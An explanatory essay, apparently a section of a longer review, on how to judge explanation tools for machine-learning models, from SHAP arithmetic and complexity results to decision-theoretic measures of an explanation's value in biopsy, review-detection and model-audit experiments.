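A small example shows what a tool can contribute to a model that people can already read. Suppose a lender calculates a score as 2 × income − debt. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 scores 6. The average applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, so the average score is 4. If income and debt are independent, the expected score depends on what the lender knows about the applicant:

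| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 |
| Income only | 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 |
| Debt only | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |
| Both | 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 |

Learning the income raises the expected score by 4, whether the lender already knows the debt (from 2 to 6) or not (from 4 to 8). Learning the debt lowers it by 2, whether or not the lender already knows the income. The SHAP values are therefore +4 for income and −2 for debt, which take the score from the average of 4 to the applicant's 6.

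The same reasoning works for any linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_jx_j$ with independent features. Adding feature $j$ to a coalition $S$ replaces the feature's average with its actual value and leaves every other term alone:

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=w_jx_j-w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$$

The difference is the same for every coalition, and the coalition weights add up to 1, so

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

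The starting point is the average prediction, $b+\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$. Lundberg and Lee state it as $b$ alone, which is correct only if the weighted averages sum to zero. In the lender's formula $b$ is zero, and starting there would give a total of 2 instead of 6. The simple formula also holds only if the features are independent. If people with high incomes tend to have large debts, learning an applicant's income changes the expected debt, and the formula fails.

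The explanation adds two facts to the lender's formula, the average income and the average debt. The rest is arithmetic that anyone with the formula could do, and it adds no new fact about the function. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with a richer group, whose average income is 6 and average debt is 2. The average score is now 10, and income contributes 2 × (5 − 6) = −2. Income now counts against the applicant, although the formula, the applicant and the score are unchanged. The explanation also omits that each extra unit of income adds 2 points, which is obvious from the formula.

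The arithmetic can still be useful. Rousseeuw plots the same quantities, each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, for a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will repay. This puts all the features on one scale, including the purpose of the loan, which has ten categories and so no single coefficient. One applicant, a young man who wants a large loan over a long period, has a predicted 48 per cent chance of repaying, and his plot shows which features lowered the prediction. Rousseeuw points out that the man could use the plot to game the model. If he said the loan was for a used car, chose a shorter period and had his mother apply instead, the prediction would rise to 89 per cent.

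This affects how researchers should measure a tool's marginal gain, including in user studies of plots. If one group sees a linear formula and another sees SHAP values, the second group gets both a more convenient layout and extra information about the average case. Giving both groups the averages would show how much the layout alone helped.

### What a fitted model leaves out

Leblanc excludes explanation tools from the definition of interpretability but recommends them even for interpretable models, because a fitted model doesn't show which training cases influenced it most, which features matter most across the population, or what data it came from.

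Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Linear regression produces almost the same line for each, about $y = 3 + 0.5x$, and their averages, standard deviations and correlations are nearly identical, but their plots look very different. The first is a noisy cloud around a line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and one outlier pulls the regression slope up to 0.5. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points have the same value of $x$, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. A person who reads only the formula cannot know which dataset it came from, or that it describes three of the four poorly.

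But SHAP would not reveal the problem in Anscombe's quartet. The fitted slope is 0.5 and the average of $x$ is 9 in all four datasets, so a case with $x = 13$ would get a SHAP value of 0.5 × (13 − 9) = 2 in each. A scatter plot would reveal the problem immediately, and so would a measure of how much the line moves when someone deletes a point. The quartet is therefore a good argument for looking at the data, but a weak one for adding a feature attribution.

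Leblanc's case for tools relies on a broad meaning of "explainability" that includes measures of fairness. A lender can leave sex out of a model and still treat women worse, because other features carry information about sex. Reading the model shows how it uses those features but not how they relate to sex, so someone has to compare outcomes for men and women. Rudin could agree with all of this, since she objects to explaining black boxes, not to collecting statistics about a model that people can read.

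Leblanc also argues that interpretable models make explanations more trustworthy. A user can check an explanation of a short tree against the tree itself, but can only compare an explanation of a black box with other explanations. For example, TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, can give a non-zero score to a feature that has no influence on the predictions. A user with a short tree could discover this by following its branches. A simple model also needs less simplifying, so its explanations should be more accurate. Leblanc cites Markus and colleagues (2023), who found that different measures of feature importance disagree less when a model has fewer features. However, Leblanc offers no experiments of his own and calls for others to test the benefits.

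A user who can check an explanation against the model may still need the tool that produced it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, even for decision trees. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions. A tree has to test the conditions one at a time, so an applicant who meets only the last one follows a path of nine noes and a yes. The yes alone guarantees approval, so the nine noes are redundant. A user might not spot this, but could easily confirm it after a tool had shown it.

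Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can be longer than necessary by any amount, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and in optimal sparse trees, the type that Rudin's argument favours. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a tic-tac-toe tree in which two of the five features are enough to settle one prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) examines an example tree in which up to 60 per cent of the features on some paths are redundant, and concludes that trees need explaining themselves and should not serve as explanations.

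That conclusion goes too far. Izza and colleagues draw theirs only if interpretability is equated with brevity, and the conditions on a redundant path, though more numerous than necessary, always guarantee the prediction. A doctor who reads three unnecessary conditions may waste time or lose focus, but is better off than one who reads an explanation that misdescribes the model. A program can also remove the redundancy quickly, by dropping conditions one at a time as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. This is why Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see good reasons to use trees and rule lists.

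### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define interpretability in terms of this kind of computational advantage. Their definition is relative to an explainability query, which is a question someone might ask about a prediction. One class of models is more interpretable than another for that query if a computer can answer it more easily for models in the first class. Formally, the query must belong to one complexity class for the first class of models and be hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second.

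One of their queries asks for the smallest number of yes-or-no features that would have to change to reverse a decision. Suppose a lender approves an applicant when

$$3\cdot\text{job}+2\cdot\text{savings}+1\cdot\text{guarantor}-2\cdot\text{past default}-2\;\ge\;0$$

An applicant with a job and savings, but no guarantor or past default, scores 3. Losing the job would lower the score by 3, and losing the savings or having a past default would lower it by 2. Finding a guarantor would only raise it. Because the size of each change doesn't depend on the others, a program can apply the largest reductions first. Without the job, the score is 0 and the lender still approves. Without the job and the savings, it is −2 and the lender refuses, so reversing the decision takes at least two changes. Even with thousands of features, the program does little more than sort the changes by size.

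For a tree, the program works upwards from the leaves. It assigns zero to each leaf with the opposite decision and infinity to each leaf with the same decision. At each question, it takes the smaller of the number from the branch the applicant follows and one plus the number from the other branch. The number at the root is the answer.

Neither shortcut works for neural networks, where the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues prove that the query is NP-complete for them. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. They obtained these results for four queries:

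| Query | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether given features guarantee the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees it | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many inputs with given features get a yes | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

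Every label except "polynomial" means that an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems require counting solutions instead of finding one.

The results mostly agree with the convention that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They also support the reply to the objection about checking, because a computer can quickly check whether a set of features guarantees a tree's decision, but finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. Whether trees or linear classifiers are more interpretable depends on the query. On the counting query, linear classifiers are formally as hard as neural networks, though a program can efficiently approximate the count only for linear classifiers.

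The amount of computation SHAP needs also depends on what it explains. The calculation was trivial for the lender's score, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, list computing exact SHAP values for a linear model's yes-or-no decisions as #P-complete. When the lender approves everyone above a threshold, one feature's contribution depends on how often the others carry the total past it, so it can no longer be calculated from that feature's term alone. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same contrast for GAMs with smooth curves. Computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time if the GAM predicts a number but is #P-complete if it predicts a category.

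These rankings measure how easily a tool can explain a model, not how easily a person can read it. A linear classifier with 10,000 words still does well on most of the queries, although Lipton's reader would need nearly 14 hours to calculate one prediction. Conversely, the paper on ensembles proves that combining only two linear models makes all its queries intractable, even though a person could read two short formulas fairly easily. Several of those queries stay tractable for ensembles with few trees.

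The results also concern the worst case as models grow, so the complexity ranking matters little for small models. A computer can try all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features almost instantly. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results focus on worst cases and depend on the choice of queries, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their approach is most useful to someone who already intends to use explanation tools and wants to know which models allow exact explanations.

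### Where a model ends and a tool begins

If a program shortens a tree's path for the reader, it is unclear whether the result is still the model or a post-hoc explanation of it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that the line between intrinsic interpretability and post-hoc explanation is vague in general. A very large tree is transparent but incomprehensible until someone extracts a few relevant rules from it. A sparse linear model is no help if its inputs are meaningless numbers from another system. Readers can also misinterpret a small model. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that people tend to assume a tree's root feature is the most important, which isn't always true.

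Some post-hoc explanations are entirely accurate about the model's behaviour, though each covers only one case. For example, a program can build a counterfactual from two neighbouring leaves of a decision tree, or plot how a prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

Sokol and Vogt's examples weaken the distinction between explanations from before and after training, but the distinction they propose instead preserves most of what Rudin cares about. They call information endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the same features, and exogenous if it comes from a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. Endogenous information is guaranteed to be truthful even if a program extracts it after training. The tree's counterfactual is endogenous, but LIME's coefficients are exogenous because they belong to a second model. The SHAP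 values of a linear score combine the model's coefficients with averages from the data, so they are accurate as long as the reader knows which averages the program used.

This is more useful than the usual division for measuring what a tool contributes. A program that lists the relevant part of a decision tree can save the reader time without adding any risk of error about the model. A surrogate such as LIME is sometimes wrong about the model, so its benefit has to outweigh the harm from those errors.

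### Explanations of black boxes in science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that even an explanation that is partly wrong about the model can help scientists learn about the world. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models they know are partly false. Oh accepts approximate explanations if scientists state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest, a position he calls "bounded factivity". He also argues that understanding comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation, expert knowledge and experiments. He calls this "mediated understanding" and says it doesn't require direct access to the model's workings.

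His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on images of pancreas tissue stained to show different types of cell, then used explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best model relied on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not on the insulin-making beta cells that researchers usually consider central to the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then quantified these observations, for example by measuring the distance in micrometres between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. This distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

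The finding about fat cells doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful, because Klein and colleagues measured the distances separately. This makes the defence convincing for science but hard to extend to Rudin's cases. A judge who reads an explanation of a risk score has to decide about bail that day and cannot run a study to check the explanation. Oh limits his argument to scientific models that researchers can access, so it doesn't cover a secret formula such as COMPAS. Even in science, an unfaithful explanation could waste researchers' time on an effect that the model never used.

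Oh also argues that people who accept an interpretable model, which only approximates the world, should have no objection in principle to an explanation that only approximates a black box. But someone who explains a black box relies on two approximations, the model's of the world and the explanation's of the model, whereas an interpretable model requires only the first. The black box would have to describe the world better than the interpretable model does, by enough to make up for the error the explanation adds. Oh admits that his defence relies mainly on one case and that he has no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

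### Designing models and explanations together

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, think that both intrinsic interpretability and post-hoc explanation have mostly failed. Many companies lack the expertise to build custom interpretable models, so they buy general-purpose black boxes. Models that their designers call interpretable are often only partly so. For example, some neural networks for text calculate attention weights, which researchers have interpreted as each word's importance. But the weights apply to intermediate results, in which earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words. Madsen and colleagues also describe a cycle in post-hoc explanation, in which researchers propose a method, others show that it is unfaithful, and someone proposes another.

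They suggest three alternatives, all of which involve training a black box with its explanations in mind:

- Developers can train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. In early versions, a second model selected the important features for the predictor, but it often learned to pass on the answer through its selection.
- Developers can make faithfulness easy to measure. The comprehensiveness test deletes the words that an explanation picks out, but an ordinary model may react strangely to any text with gaps. If it has practised on texts with missing words, the test is fairer, and a program can search for the explanation that scores best.
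- A model can produce its own explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues saw little evidence that such explanations were faithful and knew of no way to make them so. People who write training examples know what a convincing explanation looks like, but not how the model reached its answer.

The proposal to make faithfulness measurable gives the strongest reason to judge a model and its explanation tool together. A deletion test can be informative for a model trained on incomplete texts but misleading for other models, so researchers cannot rate an explanation method without saying which model it will explain. Developers can also train standard language models this way, without the structural restrictions that intrinsic interpretability usually requires.

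Madsen and colleagues' case against intrinsic interpretability is mainly about neural networks with one readable component. It doesn't apply to a list of three rules, because such a list has no hidden layers that mix the inputs. They also dismiss basic models such as decision trees as uncompetitive. That is more plausible for text than for tables of meaningful features, on which Rudin's simple models did well. They still expect intrinsic models to keep some uses, and give linear regression as an example. They would also praise a company that chose a model for its interpretability, if it also measured whether the explanations were faithful.

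## The view that an explanation is worth the improvement it brings to decisions

On the functional view, understanding a model matters only for what it helps people do, whereas supporters of the two previous views ask how well people can understand the model. Supporters of the functional view choose a task, such as deciding which patients need a biopsy, and value an explanation by how much better people do the task with it than without it. They can use this measure to compare a short decision tree, a SHAP chart and a set of similar past cases.

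Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out an early version of this position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and wanted explanations tested in conditions as close as possible to their real use. The best evidence comes from real users doing real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Researchers who can't recruit doctors can give lay people a simpler task, ideally scored the same way for a readable model and a post-hoc explanation of a black box. Counting rules or coefficients requires no people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim would mostly reserve it for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people.

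In a 2021 lecture, *Interpretability*, Kim described the aim of interpretability as "knowing enough for your goals/downstream tasks". One slide shows a decision tree with more than twenty nodes. Lipton noted that tracing one case through a large tree is easier than understanding the whole tree, so whether this one is interpretable depends on the person's goal. Kim also warned that an explanation's popularity with users is not evidence that it works.

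Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave the position a philosophical basis. He starts from the principle that rational people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. The end of an explanation depends on what is being explained, who receives the explanation and why they want it. A loan applicant with no technical training who asks why the bank refused her has little use for an account of a neural network's layers. An applicant who is curious about machine learning might want both that account and the reasons for the refusal. Nobody can say whether LIME or a counterfactual is suitable until somebody specifies the end. Buchholz observes that the European Union's data protection regulation and its draft AI Act required transparency without specifying the end it should serve.

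Unlike Buchholz's work, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to measure how well an explanation serves its purpose, provided people can express that purpose as a decision.

### Putting a value on information

Their method comes from decision theory, which values information by how much it can improve a decision. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already valued charts this way in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, using the expected gain in payoff from seeing the chart.

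A decision problem consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a utility function that gives the payoff of each action in each state, and the probabilities that connect the states with what the decision-maker can observe. The observations, or signals, may include the features $X$, the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$ and an explanation $Z$. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows all the probabilities. On seeing a signal, the agent works out how likely each state now is and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent's average payoff with signal $V$ is the rational benchmark:

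$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ the state and $u$ the utility function. An agent with no signal has to choose the same action every time, and the best it can achieve is $R_\varnothing$.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds none, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Missing a case and ordering an unnecessary biopsy then each lower the payoff by 0.5, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the patient's risk is above 0.5. The remaining numbers are invented. Of 1,200 patients, 480 are ill, so the average risk is 0.4. A doctor who sees the features can divide the patients into 600 with a risk of 0.7 and 600 with a risk of 0.1. A doctor who sees a model's explanation but not the features can divide them less sharply,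 into 600 with a risk of 0.6 and 600 with a risk of 0.2.

| What the agent sees | Biopsies | Ill patients found | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | (1,200 × 0.5)/1,200 = 0.50 |
| The explanation only | 600 | 360 | (360 + 600 × 0.5)/1,200 = 0.55 |
| The features | 600 | 420 | (420 + 600 × 0.5)/1,200 = 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues call the gain from the features, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, the theoretic value of explanation. It is 0.10 in this example. They split it into an independent part, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, which the agent could get from the explanation alone, and a contextual part, $R_X-R_Z$, which also requires the features. Each part is 0.05.

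The name is confusing because the formula for the theoretic value contains no explanation, so it gives the same result for LIME, SHAP or any other method. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it makes researchers check whether a task leaves room for improvement before they test explanations on it. If the features had divided the patients into risks of 0.45 and 0.35, the agent would still have ordered no biopsies, and even a perfect explanation of the features would not have improved this decision. But because the theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation, it can't help a hospital choose between a simple model and a black box that use the same features.

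### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

An agent who already has the features and the prediction cannot do better with an explanation that a program calculates from them. Suppose the agent's best rule uses all three. The agent could instead calculate the explanation from the other two and then apply the same rule, which would lead to the same decision for every patient. The explanation therefore can't raise the payoff. It can't lower it either, because the agent is free to ignore it. If the features include all the model's inputs, the agent can calculate the prediction too, so

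$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}=R_X$$

Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. In the biopsy example, an agent with both the features and the explanation scores 0.60, the same as with the features alone. The explanation's independent value of 0.05 is a gain only for an agent that hasn't seen the features.

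Anyone who expects an explanation to help a fully informed user must therefore assume that the user is not an ideal agent. This is a safe assumption, because the ideal agent knows how every combination of features relates to the disease and calculates instantly. An explanation can also contain facts that the ideal agent already knows but that are new to a person. For example, a nearest-example explanation may show what happened to an earlier patient, and the SHAP values for the lender's formula in the previous section depended on the average income and debt.

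Guo and colleagues describe several ways a doctor can fall short. One who reads X-rays poorly in effect sees a blurred version of the features, and may find a few importance scores easier to connect with the disease than the whole image. Another may know the risks but choose badly under pressure. If the areas the model relied on match what she knows about the disease, she can take this as a sign that the prediction is right and follow it. A doctor who doesn't know how either the features or the predictions relate to the disease can't make this comparison. Only a direct statement about the disease or the model's reliability, such as the probability that the prediction is correct, would help her.

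Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose the stricter condition that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. In their example, an AI states whether a maze has a way through and highlights a path. An ideal agent wouldn't need the path, since it follows from the layout of the maze. A person would have to solve the maze to find it but can check it in seconds. The same gap between finding an answer and checking one made tools useful for decision trees, but Fok and Weld think most tasks in explanation research lack it. For example, a list of important features doesn't let a judge check whether a defendant will reoffend.

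Guo and colleagues reject this condition. An explanation that reveals nothing about the right answer can still help people make better use of what they know. For example, a doctor might learn that a model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. This wouldn't let her check the diagnosis, but it would give her good reason to ignore the prediction and trust her own examination. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose such obvious faults, and describe verification as a matter of degree. So the two sides disagree partly about how often explanations help in this way, which only experiments can settle.

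### Comparing people with the ideal agent

To avoid crediting a tool with what its users have already worked out, Guo and colleagues collect the decisions people make without the explanation, $A^H$, and calculate how well an ideal agent would do with those decisions as its only signal, $R_{A^H}$. The human-complementary value, $R_X-R_{A^H}$, is the remaining gain that the agent could get from the features, $X$. It has an independent part, $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$, which comes from adding the explanation, $Z$, to people's decisions, and a contextual part that still requires the features.

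The behavioural value is the payoff people actually gain from the explanation. It equals $B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$, where $B$ is their average payoff with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ is their average payoff with everything except the explanation. This is the tool's marginal gain over the AI-only condition, measured by the payoff of the decision.

Suppose the doctors in the biopsy example, shown the features and the model's prediction, order 600 biopsies and find 330 ill patients. Their average payoff is 0.525. The ideal agent could do no better if it saw only their decisions, so $R_{A^H}$ is also 0.525. With the explanation, the doctors again order 600 biopsies but find 348 ill patients, which raises their average payoff to 0.54.

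| Value | Formula | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Independent part | $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Contextual part | $R_X-R_Z$ | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Human-complementary | $R_X-R_{A^H}$ | 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075 |
| Behavioural | $B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ | 0.54 − 0.525 = 0.015 |

The explanation gave the doctors a fifth of the available improvement. The ideal agent scores 0.55 with the explanation alone, more than the doctors scored with the explanation, the features and the prediction together. The explanation therefore contained more information than a researcher who knew only the figure of 0.015 might conclude. The doctors' main problem was that they used the explanation poorly, so training them might help more than replacing it. This kind of diagnosis is the framework's main advantage over simply comparing users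 with and without a tool.

The human-complementary value can be misleading, however, because it measures how much information is missing from people's decisions, not how many mistakes they make. If a doctor always makes the wrong choice, the ideal agent could reverse every decision and score as well as it would with the features. The human-complementary value would then be zero, although the doctor badly needs help.

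Guo and colleagues tried the framework on hospital records and chest X-rays. The task was to decide whether to biopsy patients who might have heart problems. Blood tests provided the true answer, and the payoffs were the same as above. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any signal. They compared LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with the opposite label. The similar cases had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, but the value of all four was well below 0.12.

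The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions were hardly more useful than no information. But Guo and colleagues inferred these decisions by applying fixed rules to radiologists' reports, which weren't written to answer this question. The example is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the calculation than as evidence of what information doctors lack.

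### The re-analysis of two experiments

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two experiments with real participants. In the earlier one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews were genuine and came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. Without help, people did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 51.1 per cent, while a linear model that used the words of the review reached 87 per cent.

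Some participants saw only the model's label, "genuine" or "deceptive". Others also saw either a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest coefficients or two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. Another group saw ten words shaded at random. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran the other experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The researchers suspected that explanations had seemed to help in earlier studies because the AI was far more accurate than the people, so they chose reviews on which their neural network was right 84 per cent of the time, about as often as unaided participants. The comparison group saw the network's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw highlighted phrases, which came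 from LIME or a human expert and supported either the predicted label or both labels. In an adaptive version, phrases supporting the other label appeared only when the network was unsure.

The table shows the gains in accuracy that Guo and colleagues calculated.

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
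| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include zero |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 | One entirely below zero |

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much useful information people's decisions lacked without explanations. In the hotel task, those decisions contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal agent could have used, so explanations could improve them considerably. In the other task, the highlights added almost nothing to the information people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues claim that a pilot study without explanations would have been enough to predict the disappointing result.

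That claim is too strong. By their own account, most of an explanation's potential lies in helping people use the features, and highlights with no independent value could still do that. The experiments also differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' comparison group saw the network's confidence, while Lai and Tan's saw only a label. People who saw the confidence were already right 89 per cent of the time on the beer reviews, so explanations could add at most 11 percentage points. The AI was also much better than people at spotting fake reviews but only about as good as them at judging sentiment. Two experiments aren't enough to tell these possible causes apart.

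### What the random heatmaps imply

The random heatmaps produced about two-thirds of the gain from real ones, although the shading had nothing to do with how the model worked. The likely reason is that any heatmap made people more willing to follow the label. Suppose people follow a share $t$ of the model's labels, without regard to which ones are right. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so their accuracy is

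$$0.87\,t+0.13\,(1-t)=0.13+0.74\,t$$

For every ten more labels out of a hundred that people follow, they get about seven more answers right. Participants with real heatmaps followed 78.7 per cent of the labels. The formula gives an accuracy of 71 per cent at that rate, and they reached 72.5 per cent. Participants with random heatmaps followed 73.4 per cent, for which the formula gives 67 per cent, and they reached about 69 per cent. Greater trust in the label can therefore account for most of the gain in both groups.

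This would be harmful with a worse model. If the labels were right only 45 per cent of the time, every additional label that people followed would lower their expected accuracy. Bansal and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. Highlighting the case for the predicted label made people more accurate when the network was right but less accurate on beer reviews when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

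People followed the label significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones, and Lai and Tan concluded that the real ones had value beyond "the placebo effect". Heatmaps also slightly improved accuracy in a group that never saw a label. Lai and Tan suspected that this gain depended on three practice reviews. One participant had noticed that the deceptive practice review contained many highlighted uses of "my" and applied that pattern to later reviews.

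A strict supporter of the functional view could accept that random shading was worth 0.07 in this task. But a line of text saying that the model was about 87 per cent accurate raised people's accuracy to 74.6 per cent, more than the real heatmaps or the similar reviews did, so someone who only wanted people to follow a good model more often would not need an explanation tool.

To measure what an explanation's content contributes, researchers should compare it with a meaningless explanation in the same format rather than with the AI-only condition. With this comparison, the heatmap's gain falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, and the intervals for the real and random heatmaps overlap heavily. The random heatmap results also support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better decisions don't prove an explanation is faithful.

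### Explanations that highlight what people miss

If explanations help by supplying information that people have overlooked, a tool could look for that information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, modified SHAP to do so. Instead of dividing the prediction among the features, their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides the improvement in payoff that the prediction could bring to people's own decisions. A feature that strongly affects the prediction gets a low score if people already take it into account.

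Guo, Wu and colleagues tested it with 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then saw an AI's predictions and revised the guesses. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, including the two that people couldn't use well, while the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs so that both were about equally accurate.

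With the first AI, people's percentage error fell by 5.96 points when they saw only its prediction, 5.88 points when they also saw ordinary SHAP, and 6.94 points when the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out were highlighted as well. Ordinary SHAP added nothing to the prediction alone, while the highlights added about one point. With the second AI, error fell by only 5.31 points with highlights. This makes it less likely that the highlights simply increased trust, since that should have helped with both AIs. A group with random highlights would have tested this directly.

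The gain is small, and Guo, Wu and colleagues made it easier to achieve by hiding the meaning of two features. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests in real workplaces. To calculate the scores, they had to collect people's unaided guesses beforehand, which would be expensive for a task that requires doctors.

### An audit of a language model

Guo and colleagues also applied their framework to tools for looking inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as insults or legal language.

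Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the comment, the continuation, and descriptions of one to five of the most important autoencoder features, and had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

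With three features, an ideal agent could obtain nearly all the available information from the explanation alone, and further features added little. The auditor's accuracy rose by the following amounts:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

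Guo and colleagues simulated the human auditor's decisions with a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. They conclude that the auditor failed to extract much of the information in the explanations, and they suggest training as a remedy. The results measure how well Qwen used descriptions it had written itself, and people might do better or worse.

The comparison also wasn't entirely fair, because only the instructions with features began by describing Qwen as a security analyst checking a model for toxicity. Some of the gain could come from that wording. The rise from one feature to five is more reliable, because those instructions differed only in the number of features.

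### Choosing the payoffs and grouping the cases

The payoffs someone chooses for the framework can decide whether an explanation has any value. In the biopsy example, missing a case was as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose missing a case is instead nearly six times as bad, so that the payoff for leaving a patient alone falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The agent now orders a biopsy for anyone whose risk is above 0.15, which means everyone when there is no signal. The explanation divides patients into groups with risks of 0.6 and 0.2, both above the threshold, so the agent still orders a biopsy for everyone and the explanation's independent value drops from 0.05 to zero. The features still identify the group with a risk of 0.1, but their value falls from 0.10 to 0.025.

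Guo and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs are often unclear. For example, doctors may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation for every possible threshold. If one explanation does at least as well as another at all of them, people can agree on which is more informative without agreeing on payoffs. The researchers also suggest reporting the lowest theoretic value across all thresholds, which is less useful. In the biopsy example, this value is zero because at a threshold of 0.05 the agent orders a biopsy for everyone, whatever the features show. The same will happen in any task where the features never make the agent nearly certain. Avoiding this would mean excluding unreasonable thresholds, which again requires a judgement about payoffs, though a less exact one.

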